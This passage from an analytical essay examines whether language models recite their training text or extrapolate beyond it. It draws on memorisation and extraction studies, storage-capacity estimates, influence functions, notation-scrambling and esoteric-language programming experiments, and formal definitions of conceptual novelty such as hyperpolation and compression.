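For single books, they compared each one with a later book by the same author. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave it a higher probability than any passage in the later book, after removing quotations from older works. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But the threshold is extremely low. If an ending has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

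$$1-(1-p)^n$$

and at p = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Much of what a model has memorised in this statistical sense will therefore never appear in an answer.

Exact tests also miss near-copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, define these by edit distance, counted in tokens. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training text, again with 50-token endings:

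| What counts as reproduction | Exact ending | Ending within five edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's single most probable continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Matching continuations have a total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The bottom-row figures are lower bounds, because the search can miss some continuations. Even so, the usual exact test finds less than a quarter as many passages as the most inclusive one. Rates stayed near zero for text from after the training cutoff. In a similar test with *The Great Gatsby*, the differences were often trivial, such as the spacing around a dash.

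An average over Wikipedia is a poor guide to how much models copy from famous texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 10% of a book or less in most of their experiments. But when asked to continue the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of it nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%.

Deleting a passage from the training text doesn't always stop a model from producing it. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete exactly. They deleted those passages and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Stricter filters, which also deleted partial matches, reduced this to about 1%. The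 passages the models could still complete had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, shared shorter fragments with other documents, or followed an obvious pattern such as counting.

Liu and colleagues conclude that n-gram overlap does not adequately define whether a passage is in the training text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues accept that near-duplicates count as training text, but reject the idea that this makes verbatim output unreliable evidence of memory. They argue that a model that has seen a near-duplicate of a passage has seen the passage. That seems right, and it also weakens claims of novelty, because even when a search finds no exact match, the model may have seen the same text in a slightly different form.

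### How much a model can store

Estimates of how much a model can store put a rough limit on how much training text it can copy. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which a model can predict only by storing it because it has no patterns to learn. Across models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

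The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on what it has to learn and how often it sees that material. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li with facts about invented people. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in small models that learned random labels. For large language models, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines earlier results into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

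If 3.6 bits per parameter also held for a model of 32 billion parameters, the model could store about 115 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. Spread over 4.6 trillion tokens of training text, that is 0.025 bits per token. Even well-compressed prose takes a bit or two per token, so the model could hold only a few percent of its training text word for word if it stored nothing else, and most of what it writes can't be recitation.

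The same arithmetic gives a very different result for formal mathematics. Mathlib's two million lines come to perhaps 50 million tokens, which would fit into that space many hundreds of times over. Storage limits therefore don't rule out that a model has memorised the entire library, but they don't show that it has. Freeborn describes a well-known experiment in which networks large enough to fit random labels perfectly still did well on new examples when trained on real labels. Morris and colleagues found that once a model's storage is full, it begins to generalise and its memory for individual examples declines.

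### Which documents affected an answer

A search tool finds documents that resemble an answer, but an answer may owe more to documents that don't resemble it at all. Influence methods estimate how much less probable the answer would have been if the model had trained without a particular document. Removing the document and retraining would settle the matter, but would take a full training run for each document. Influence functions approximate the result from the finished model:

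$$\text{influence}(z,q)\approx \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z)$$

Here z is the document and q is the answer. Each gradient (∇) measures how the log probability of a text responds to a small change in each weight. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. The score is high when the weight changes that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable.

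The matrix H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it for a model with billions of weights. They also have to calculate a gradient for every document they score. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu and colleagues judge influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens, which is partly why they search for matching text instead.

The results are also hard to check. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark for fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. Researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts, identify the facts it gets right only afterwards, and test whether a method retrieves the abstracts that express them. But a method scores well by finding abstracts that state the fact, and those may not be the ones that most affected the model's answer.

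Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to rank documents from a 2.5-billion-token sample of pre-training text by their influence on two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The most influential documents for factual questions often contained the answer, while those for mathematical problems usually didn't. Many of the documents for mathematical problems instead demonstrated a procedure for solving that type of problem, such as a formula or a piece of code. The same document often influenced the answers to several problems that needed the same procedure.

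This is good evidence against the simplest account of copying, in which a model looks up each answer, but it doesn't distinguish lightly changed text from new text. Given a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers, a model could learn the procedure or use the solution as a template and change the numbers. The sample was also a small part of the pre-training text, so the answer could have been in a document outside it.

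### When the training text is secret

All these methods except the extraction tests need access to the training text, and extraction tests are also more convincing when researchers know what the model was trained on. Outsiders lack this access for most leading models. Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov (2024), in *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad*, point out that the most accurate prover on MiniF2F at the time had proved 2 of the benchmark's 20 olympiad problems, but its training set was secret, so outsiders could not check whether it had worked out those two proofs or reproduced them from its training text. They add that even a known training set may be too large to compare easily with a test. OLMoTrace has since made exact comparison fast for a few open models, but not for the closed models that get the most attention.

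Even with access to the training text, researchers would need to know how much overlap to expect. Cooper and colleagues' comparison for Wikipedia suggests a way to estimate this for proofs. If several people proved the same theorem in Lean without seeing one another's work, the overlap between their proofs would show how much comes from the language and the problem alone. A model's proof would look copied only if it matched the training text much more closely than that. The difference might be too small to detect in a three-line proof but should be obvious in one of several hundred lines. Researchers without the training text can search the web instead, but they would miss private documents and most of the text that developers generate with other models.

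## New text about familiar concepts

To test whether an output is textual extrapolation, someone first has to choose a measure of distance. Let T be the set of passages in a model's training text and d(y, z) the distance between two passages, such as their edit distance. An output y is textual extrapolation at threshold τ if

$$\min_{z\in T} d(y,z) > \tau$$

This means even the nearest training passage is further than τ from the output. The condition depends only on the strings, not on whether the output is true. The distance to the nearest passage measures the degree of extrapolation.

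### Three hard cases

The product of 48,273,916 and 70,518,239 is 3,404,191,545,953,924. There are about 4,000 trillion different pairs of eight-digit numbers. Even if every one of the 4.6 trillion tokens in OLMo 2 32B's training text had been a different product, they would have covered fewer than one pair in 800. The answer for a randomly chosen pair is therefore almost certainly new text, but the method, long multiplication, is in school arithmetic books. Changing the answer's last digit from 4 to 5 makes it wrong but leaves it about as far from the training text as before.

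Translation into a rare language is harder to classify, because it is unclear how much of a language a model must have seen before it counts as familiar. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish suffix meaning "without" that has four forms. The form depends on the noun's last vowel. After o or u it is -suz, so "without a robot" is *robotsuz*. A model that has learned this rule can add the suffix to a noun it has never seen with that ending, which is new text about a familiar concept. If the training text included only a few Turkish sentences, the model would have to work out the rule itself. That looks more like forming a concept, unless the model already knew similar rules from other languages.

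A sonnet about a dishwasher filter is easier to classify. The form comes from thousands of published sonnets, the facts come from manuals, and the lines are new. Cao likewise describes poems as learned forms that the model extends beyond its data, and adds that models can reproduce Shakespeare's form without the same emotional effect. Even if the subject is new for a sonnet, the poem isn't a new concept by the definition used here, because the training text supplied both the form and the subject. A comparison in the poem that nobody had made before would be a better candidate.

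### Invented citations

Cao thinks "hallucination" is the wrong word for an invented citation because it implies a malfunction. In Cao's view, the model is working as its developers intended when it goes beyond its training text. The same ability lets it write poems and paraphrase sources, which makes it harder to tell which copyrighted works it learned from. Cao finds it inconsistent to admire the poems but treat the invented citations as evidence that the model doesn't work.

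Pre-training rewards probable text, so "working as intended" fits it, but developers also want correct answers. Yousefzadeh and Cao themselves noted in 2023 that developers had begun to restrict models to links and references they had already seen.

Cao also appeals to Wiener's tolerance for approximately correct answers. By that standard, a plausible book that doesn't exist is acceptable. But the standard suits quantities that can be nearly right, such as a forecast of an aircraft's position, which is still useful if it is ten metres off. A citation with one wrong digit in its identifier leads to a different article or to none.

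The main objection to explaining invented citations as extrapolation is that they are false because no such article exists, however close they are to the training text. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2024, and the model cites a real article from 2025 and an article that nobody wrote. Both citations may be equally far from the training text, but only the second is false. A false citation can also be very close to the training text, for example if the model changes the year in a real one from 2019 to 2018. If the model copies a bad reference from someone's essay, it hasn't extrapolated at all. Extrapolation does help explain why the model has to guess, because its training text may contain the reference only once, or never.

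### Changing the notation and keeping the concept

The hard cases show that new text can be right or wrong, but they don't show what a model relied on to write it. A better test changes only a problem's wording or notation and compares the model's scores on the two versions. A model that has only stored familiar proofs should do badly on the changed version, because the stored text no longer fits. The score should hardly change if the model has learned, for example, what implication is and can use it under any symbol. This reasoning assumes that the changed version is no harder in any other way, and most disputes about these experiments are over that assumption.

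Early experiments used counterfactual tasks, which keep a familiar procedure but change one of its usual assumptions. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in base ten but 82 in base nine, where you carry at nine instead of ten. Yousefzadeh and Cao cite tests of this general kind by Wu and colleagues in 2023 as suggesting that GPT-4 was mostly good at reciting and not at reasoning. That result is now mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, an answer of 81 to the base-nine question would have been ambiguous, because the model might not have understood number bases, or might have understood them but lapsed into the more common base ten.

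Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2025) studied language models in *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities*. They changed only one symbol in the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", replacing the arrow for "if … then" with a spade. The axiom φ → (ψ → φ) became φ ♠ (ψ ♠ φ). The prompt gave the axioms and the one rule of inference, that Q follows from P ♠ Q and P, which is everything a prover needs to know about ♠.

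Five models each attempted two standard theorems three times per condition, without a proof checker. The prompt listed either all 14 axioms or only the two or three that the proof needs. One of the researchers, who has a master's degree in mathematics, compared each attempt with a reference proof. These are the shares of steps that the two strongest models got right:

| Model | Axioms in the prompt | With → | With ♠ |
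| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | Only those needed | 87% | 72% |
| Claude 3 Opus | All 14 | 67% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Only those needed | 30% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | All 14 | 10% | 7% |

The paper's text highlights a fall from 87% to 33% for Claude 3 Opus, but that fall combines the effects of two changes, the new symbol and the longer list of axioms. The symbol alone lowered the score by 15 points with the short list and 33 with the long one. Each figure is based on about six proofs, so only the largest differences are meaningful. The other three models, all small and open, scored 10% or less even with the arrow, so their scores had little room to fall.

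The spade also helped GPT-3.5 Turbo keep to the supplied rules. Given all 14 axioms, it did so in every attempt with the spade but in only half of its attempts with the usual arrow. Dias-Alexiou and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar symbol makes a model less likely to retrieve material from its training text, including unhelpful material. If so, these older models did depend partly on how the notation looked.

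### Lean without meaningful names

Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, scrambled nearly all the names at once. The problems came from the Natural Number Game, an introduction to Lean that builds arithmetic from a few axioms. Li randomly altered the characters in the names of definitions, operators, axioms and theorems, at five strengths. The first line below is a rule for addition, where `succ b` is the number after b, and the second shows what a fully scrambled version might look like:

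```
add a (succ b) = succ (add a b)
kq3 a (v9ω b) = v9ω (kq3 a b)
```

The two lines have the same structure. Each prompt supplied the definitions, the earlier theorems and a list of permitted tactics, so a model could in principle work out how `kq3` behaves. Li tested five models on 68 problems and gave each model five attempts per problem at each level of scrambling. Lean checked the finished proofs, but the models got no feedback and could not revise.

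Scrambling made GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly less accurate (p = 0.024 and 0.0001). A p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if scrambling had no effect. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which Li classes as reasoning models, showed no significant change in accuracy (p = 0.16, 0.086 and 0.31). All five models took significantly longer to answer. Li gives the p-values as numbers but the scores only in a plot. The non-significant results don't rule out a drop in accuracy, since GPT-5's p-value was not far above the usual cutoff of 0.05 and five runs per level could miss a small drop.

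Li calls the ability to build a proof from local definitions alone "architectural reasoning", and concedes that a model might bypass it by recognising ordinary arithmetic under the strange names. No model's output mentioned doing this. A model that did so would fail Li's test but provide good evidence of a learned concept, because recognising addition from its defining equations requires having learned something about addition that doesn't depend on the word "add".

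### Language puzzles and a human comparison

Khouja and colleagues also tested people, which makes the drop they found easier to interpret. They took 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. For each puzzle, they wrote rules for swapping letters that would keep the solution intact. In the Turkish puzzle, the vowels had to move in pairs because swapping them freely would have broken the pattern behind -siz and -suz. The originals and up to six altered versions of each puzzle gave 6,995 short questions.

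The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles, while the top score on the altered ones was 0.48, by GPT-5. Khouja and colleagues also gave 172 people either an original or an altered version of one of six fairly easy puzzles. People scored 5.7% lower on the altered versions, so the unfamiliar spelling probably accounts for some of the models' drop. The comparison is rough, because the models were tested on puzzles of every difficulty.

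The rest of the loss need not come from memorised questions, because scores also fell on puzzles from the 2025 competition that had not yet been published when the models were tested. In a separate check, GPT-4o got 8% of answers right on original puzzles even without the information needed to solve them, but only 2% on altered ones. One of its correct answers was *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*, Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales". GPT-4o knew some Welsh, and changing the letters made that knowledge useless. A Welsh-speaking contestant would have lost the same advantage. Khouja and colleagues are right that the original scores overstate how well models infer rules, but knowing Welsh is more than having memorised particular Welsh sentences.

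### Programming languages with little published code

The largest drop is in programming. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. They asked for solutions in Python and JavaScript, and then in five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands for moving along a tape of numbers and changing them. Befunge-98 programs lie on a grid, and execution can change direction. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs look like play scripts, and Unlambda programs are built by applying functions to one another.

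Each of the five models received the language's documentation but had no web access. In some conditions they also saw what their program had done on the test cases and could revise it up to five times, but they couldn't run code themselves. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The best result in any esoteric language was 9 out of 80, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 when it could revise its programs. Every problem solved in an esoteric language came from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

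Sharma and Chopra attribute the drop mainly to scarce training text. But in a follow-up from the same group, the same model did far better with tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let six models edit files, run programs as often as they liked and submit up to three solutions per problem for hidden tests. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. GPT-5.4's results changed as follows:

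| Language | Tagged GitHub repositories | Best score without running code | Score with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6% | 99% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 3% | 100% |

Python has 684,596 such repositories. Scarcity may explain part of the gap between Python and the four languages, but it doesn't explain how the four rank against each other. Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace, yet it had the best score without tools, while every model scored zero on Whitespace.

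The strongest models often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. To add two integers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80 fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. The ban also removed access to the command line, so losing its other uses may explain some of the drop.

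Weaker models gained little from written advice to use generators, but some gained a lot from working helper code. With a small library of it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems instead of 12, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53 instead of 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini seem to have been unable to write the helper code themselves, even when told about the strategy.

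With tools, GPT-5.4 produced correct programs in all four languages, so its low scores in the first experiment did not mean that it couldn't learn the rules of Brainfuck from a manual. The results also support part of the claim about familiar text, because the best models did much of their work in Python, a familiar language, and used scripts to generate the unfamiliar code.

### Other explanations for a drop

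Models may score poorly in esoteric languages because these languages are hard for anyone to write in. Sharma and Chopra reply that models have solved olympiad problems and open mathematical questions, so difficulty alone shouldn't reduce their scores to single digits. This somewhat misses the objection, which is about the difficulty of the language, not the problems. Adding two numbers is easy, but writing 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck without a mistake is hard. Sharma and Chopra also propose a better test, in which researchers would invent a small language, keep its difficulty fixed and vary how much of it a model sees in training. They cite an experiment with Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples seem to help more when the new language resembles a familiar one.

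Tokenisation is another possible cause. A model may read `succ` as one token and a random string as four, so it has more chances to make a mistake when copying the random string. If it gets each token right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it completes 200 tokens without an error 82% of the time, but 800 tokens only 45% of the time. For Whitespace, Sharma and Chopra checked that current tokenisers keep spaces, tabs and line breaks separate and can reproduce a working program exactly. This rules out a basic encoding fault, as the later perfect scores with tools confirm. The models failed because they wrote visible characters, even when told not to. Whether tokenisation explains the results for Li's scrambled names is still open. Replacing `add` and `succ` with ordinary words such as `river` and `table`, which have no relevant meaning but need few tokens, would be one way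 to find out.

The longer answer times in Li's experiment are weak evidence of recitation. Li measured the time between sending each query and receiving the reply, so longer names that take more tokens to write would increase it. People also slow down when a textbook uses unfamiliar notation, which doesn't show that they had only memorised the old symbols. A program that looked up stored proofs would be more likely to fail on the scrambled version than to solve it slowly.

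Newer reasoning models shrink the gap in at least some tasks. In Li's experiment, which used only a few rules and stated them all in the prompt, their accuracy did not fall significantly. On the altered language puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 with extended reasoning and 0.30 without it, but even the best reasoning models did worse than on the originals. In the esoteric languages, reasoning helped very little when models couldn't run code, while GPT-5.4 with tools nearly closed the gap. A large drop on a single attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the underlying concept. A small drop is better evidence that it has learned something abstract, provided its score on the original version was high enough to leave room for a large one.

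### Declining to answer

Yousefzadeh and Cao's proposal that models decline to extrapolate too far would depend on developers, who know what is in the training text. Developers could measure how often a model proves theorems missing from that text, publish the result, and have the model decline those it is unlikely to prove. Yousefzadeh and Cao would make an exception for poems and fiction, where users may want the model to go far beyond the training text. They also observed that GPT-4 already declined to prove some theorems, but it tended to decline the harder ones and gave nonsensical proofs of easy ones.

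The proposal contains two rules, one to decline when the answer is probably wrong and the other to decline when it is far from the training text. They give the same result only if errors rise reliably with distance, and the programming experiments show how much the results can differ. If a model refused to write in any language with fewer than 3,000 tagged repositories on GitHub, a rough proxy for distance, it would refuse all four languages in the table. For GPT-5.4 with tools, this would have prevented 1 failure and 319 correct programs. For the same model with only the documentation and a single attempt, it would have prevented 314 failures and 6 correct programs. The languages were equally rare in both cases, so a rule based on rarity can't distinguish the case where refusing helps from the case where it doesn't.

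The first rule also has to take account of what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an answer is correct, b the benefit of a correct answer and c the cost of a wrong one. Answering is worthwhile on average if pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a false citation in a court filing does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should be more than 90% sure of a citation before giving it. If a faulty proof that Lean will reject does only a hundredth as much harm as a correct proof does good, the model should attempt a proof whenever its chance of being correct is above about 1%. Declining every unfamiliar theorem would then lose many correct proofs to avoid mistakes that Lean catches easily.

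A distance rule would also let some errors through. It would accept the real citation with the wrong year, because almost all of its text is familiar, and reject the correct product of two eight-digit numbers. It is safer to check each answer against whatever makes it true, by doing the multiplication with a calculator or looking up the cited article in a library catalogue. The catalogue may list real articles that the training text never mentioned.

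## Going beyond familiar concepts

When a model multiplies two eight-digit numbers, the answer can be new text even though multiplication is a familiar concept. Conceptual extrapolation means using or forming a concept that the training text did not supply, but people can disagree about whether the text supplied it. For example, no whole number or fraction squares to 27, and mathematicians gave 27 a square root, 3√3 or about 5.196, by widening their idea of what a number is. Suppose a model's training text covered only whole numbers and fractions, and the model's output included a proposal for a number like this. One reader might call it a new concept, while another might say that the model had combined "number", "square" and "between 5 and 6", all of which were in its training text.

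### Changing the rules

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a sonnet about a dishwasher filter. Exploratory creativity finds something new within existing rules, such as a chess opening that nobody has played. Transformational creativity changes the rules. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, quotes Boden's description of it as "done by altering, adding, or deleting dimensions of the original conceptual space".

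Boden's categories depend on how one describes the space beforehand, as the hull does. For example, giving 27 a square root looks transformational if one starts from the rule that every number is a ratio of two whole numbers, because it drops that rule. Someone who thinks of numbers as points on a ruler could call it exploratory, since the ruler already has a point at about 5.196 that only needs a name.

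### Hyperpolation

The philosopher Ord makes the idea of adding a dimension precise. Suppose all the known examples lie on one line in a plane, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0).

| New point | Where it is | Ord's term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | On the line, between known points | Interpolation |
| (5, 0) | On the line, beyond the known points | Extrapolation |
| (2, 1) | Off the line | Hyperpolation |

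Interpolation still means staying inside the convex hull. Extrapolation now covers only points outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, which allows negative weights as long as the weights add up to 1. The point (5, 0) qualifies because it is 5/3 of (3, 0) minus 2/3 of (0, 0). No choice of weights can produce (2, 1), since every known point has 0 as its second coordinate. Hyperpolation covers everything outside both hulls, which Balestriero and colleagues would call extrapolation.

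Marcus's network, which learned to repeat even numbers but failed on odd ones, fits Ord's scheme well. Even numbers all end in 0 in binary, so the training data lie in a flat slice of the space. Odd numbers all lie outside that slice, so repeating them required the network to hyperpolate, which it failed to do.

It isn't obvious that data on a line can reveal anything about the rest of the plane. Ord's main example is the curve

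$$f(x)=\cos\sqrt{x^2+400}$$

The 400 looks arbitrary. Replacing it with y² gives

$$f(x,y)=\cos\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$$

which is a circular ripple, like the one a pebble makes in a pond. The original curve is the slice through the ripple at y = 20 or y = −20. Similarly, the hyperbola √(x² + 1) is a slice through a cone, which is why a lamp can throw a hyperbola of light onto a wall. In both cases the whole shape is simpler than the slice, and Ord takes this as the reason for preferring it to the infinitely many other surfaces that contain the same curve. One of those is always available: copying the curve unchanged into the new dimension.

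Mathematics has a famous case of the same kind. The series 1 − x² + x⁴ − x⁶ + … adds up to 1/(1 + x²) when x is between −1 and 1 but diverges outside that interval, although nothing unusual happens to 1/(1 + x²) at 1 or −1. The explanation lies off the number line, in the complex plane, where 1/(1 + x²) becomes infinite at i and −i, the square roots of −1, which are both at distance 1 from zero.

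Ord suggested in 2024 that AI systems lacked fundamental creativity because of their limited ability to hyperpolate. The formal definition is hard to apply to such systems. The affine hull of a thousand photographs with 3,072 coordinates each can't fill the space, so nearly every new photograph counts as hyperpolation. With 50,000 varied photographs, the affine hull probably fills the whole space, so no new photograph does. The definition is informative only when the data lie in a slice of the space and someone knows which slice. Ord also allows a looser version, in which a new variable is added to a function that had been complete without it. This is closer to what people mean by a new concept, but the data no longer determine which variables are missing.

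### Understanding real patterns

Freeborn instead asks when a system understands something. On this account, the system needs an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable rules that connect the model to the thing it represents, and reliable predictions. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Freeborn counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts clearly better than chance. For example, the instruction "multiply the number by itself" is much shorter than a list of the squares of 0 to 999 and, unlike the list, also works for 1,000 and every other number.

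So understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that neural networks often understand in fragments that each work locally but don't add up to a few general principles. A Chinese newspaper article by 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough"), describes a good example. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model of orbits several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong.

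Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment because they raise two questions: whether they understand language, and whether understanding language gives them an understanding of the world. The account also measures how well a model understands a concept, not whether the concept is new. A model that fully understands multiplication has grasped a real pattern but has no new concept. The account does provide a test for output that seems to contain a new idea, which is that the idea should help the model make correct predictions about unseen cases.

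### Is everything a recombination?

Critics often say that a language model merely recombines its training text. Taken strictly, the argument is:

1. An output that only combines concepts from the training text contains no new concept.
2. Any concept that someone can define can be built by combining earlier ones.
3. A large training text contains the earlier concepts, such as number, set, "not" and "every".
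4. Therefore no output that anyone can define contains a new concept.

The same reasoning would prove that no mathematician with a good library has ever had a new concept, so something in it is wrong.

Some concepts may not be combinations of earlier ones. Perhaps a person who sees red for the first time gains a concept that no definition could have given. This possibility hardly matters in mathematics, because each of Mathlib's 107,386 definitions builds on earlier material, down to the foundations of Lean. The claim about large training texts is also hard to deny for current models. The remaining claim is that a combination of old concepts can't be new, and calculus is a good test of it.

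Long before calculus, mathematicians knew the slope of a straight line, which is its rise divided by its run, and the areas of many shapes. On the curve y = x², the slope of the straight line from the point at x to the point at x + h is

$$\frac{(x+h)^2-x^2}{h}=2x+h$$

As h shrinks, this approaches 2x, the slope of the curve at x. The formula can't be evaluated at h = 0, where it gives 0/0. The region under the line y = 2x between 0 and x is a triangle with base x and height 2x, so its area is x². The slope of x² is 2x, so finding slopes and finding areas undo each other. This holds for every continuous curve, so anyone who can find slopes can find areas by working backwards.

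Having the ingredients of a new concept is very different from finding the combination that produces it. A critic could call calculus a recombination of things in any library of 1650, because subtraction and division were old and nineteenth-century mathematicians defined "approaches" using only inequalities and phrases such as "for every". But that description starts from a combination someone had already found. Reading the whole library would not have taught anyone calculus. There are about 10²⁵ ways to pick five of Mathlib's definitions in order, and almost none of them leads to useful mathematics.

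The earlier labels don't settle the case either. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so letting slope vary with position looks like hyperpolation, with the straight line as a special case. But at x = 3, the formula gives 5.9 for h = −0.1 and 6.1 for h = 0.1, and the slope of the curve, 6, is halfway between. This major step in mathematics is therefore interpolation if h is the coordinate.

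### A limit on recombination

A usable definition of a new concept has to exclude both short, obvious combinations of familiar concepts and long, pointless ones. "The number of buses that pass a red house on Tuesdays in prime-numbered years" is probably a new combination, but it doesn't help explain anything.

Let L(c | T) be the length in bits of the shortest definition of a concept c, for a writer who may refer to anything in the training text T. Let D be a body of facts, such as the slopes and areas of many curves. Then c is conceptual extrapolation at threshold k if

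$$L(c\mid T)>k \quad\text{and}\quad L(c\mid T)+L(D\mid T,c)<L(D\mid T)$$

The first condition requires c to be far from everything in T. If T already defines c, even under another name, a writer can point to the passage. In OLMo 2 32B's 4.6 trillion tokens, specifying where a passage starts takes about 42 bits and specifying where it ends takes another 42, so k should be above 84. The second condition requires c to shorten the description of D by more than the length of c's own definition. This is Freeborn's requirement that a real pattern must compress the data, and it rules out the buses.

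Calculus counts as a new concept relative to a library of 1650 because it gave a single method for finding areas under curves that had each needed a separate argument. If a user's prompt explains a concept that the training text T lacks, a model may use the concept without having formed it. To test whether the model formed the concept itself, one checks the concept against T and the prompt together, instead of T alone.

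No program can find the shortest description in general, and the lengths depend on the language of the definitions, so in practice one would have to compare actual definitions in an agreed language, such as Lean. The threshold is also a choice, so conceptual novelty is a matter of degree, which seems to match how experts talk. When an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance and mentioned new, small-scale abstractions, but also said it drew together ideas already in the literature.

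### Experiments with known training data

Researchers can avoid searching trillions of tokens by creating the training data themselves. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) uses formal languages, sets of strings that obey fixed rules. A simple example is the language of ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Its two rules are that each string has as many a's as b's and that every a comes before every b.

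Mészáros and colleagues then give a model a prompt that breaks at least one rule and check whether the completion still follows the others. In the example, a prompt that starts with b breaks the rule about order. A model that had learned the two rules separately could still make the numbers of a's and b's equal, for instance by completing b to ba or baab. If it had learned only the overall shape of the strings, it would have no basis for completing the prompt, since no training string starts with b. They compare several kinds of network on this task, including linear and recurrent networks, state space models and the Transformer, the design behind most chatbots.

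To work out what an ideal learner should do with a broken prompt, they use the Solomonoff prior, which weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. This is a formal counterpart of Ord's preference for the ripple over more complicated surfaces. The experiments cleanly test whether a model can separate rules it has only seen together, but not whether it can find a rule that its data never followed.

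*OMEGA* (2025) brings Boden's categories to mathematics problems, with matched training and test problems for each:

| Kind of generalisation | What changes between training and test | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explorative | The problem gets more complex | From an octagon to a dodecagon |
| Compositional | The solution needs several learned methods together | Greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials |
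| Transformative | The learned method has to give way to a different approach | From listing cases to a clever argument in reverse |

Finding the roots shared by x² − 3x + 2 and x² − 5x + 6 is an example of the compositional kind. Their greatest common divisor is x − 2, so the shared root is 2. Counting the matches in a knockout tournament is a familiar example of the transformative kind. With 100 players, one can add up the matches round by round, or notice that each match eliminates one player and 99 players must be eliminated, so there are 99 matches.

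The design separates failures that an ordinary test score would lump together, but it controls only the additional training. The tournament trick may well have been in the underlying model's pre-training data. If so, a correct answer would mean that the model had retrieved a familiar idea at the right moment, which is a useful skill, but the concept wouldn't be new by the definition above.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

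*OMEGA* tests which mathematical skills a model can learn from reinforcement learning. A well-known reason to expect few is that a reward can only strengthen answers the model already produces. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Training might raise its first-attempt success rate to 90%, which would look like a new ability even though the original model could already find the answer.

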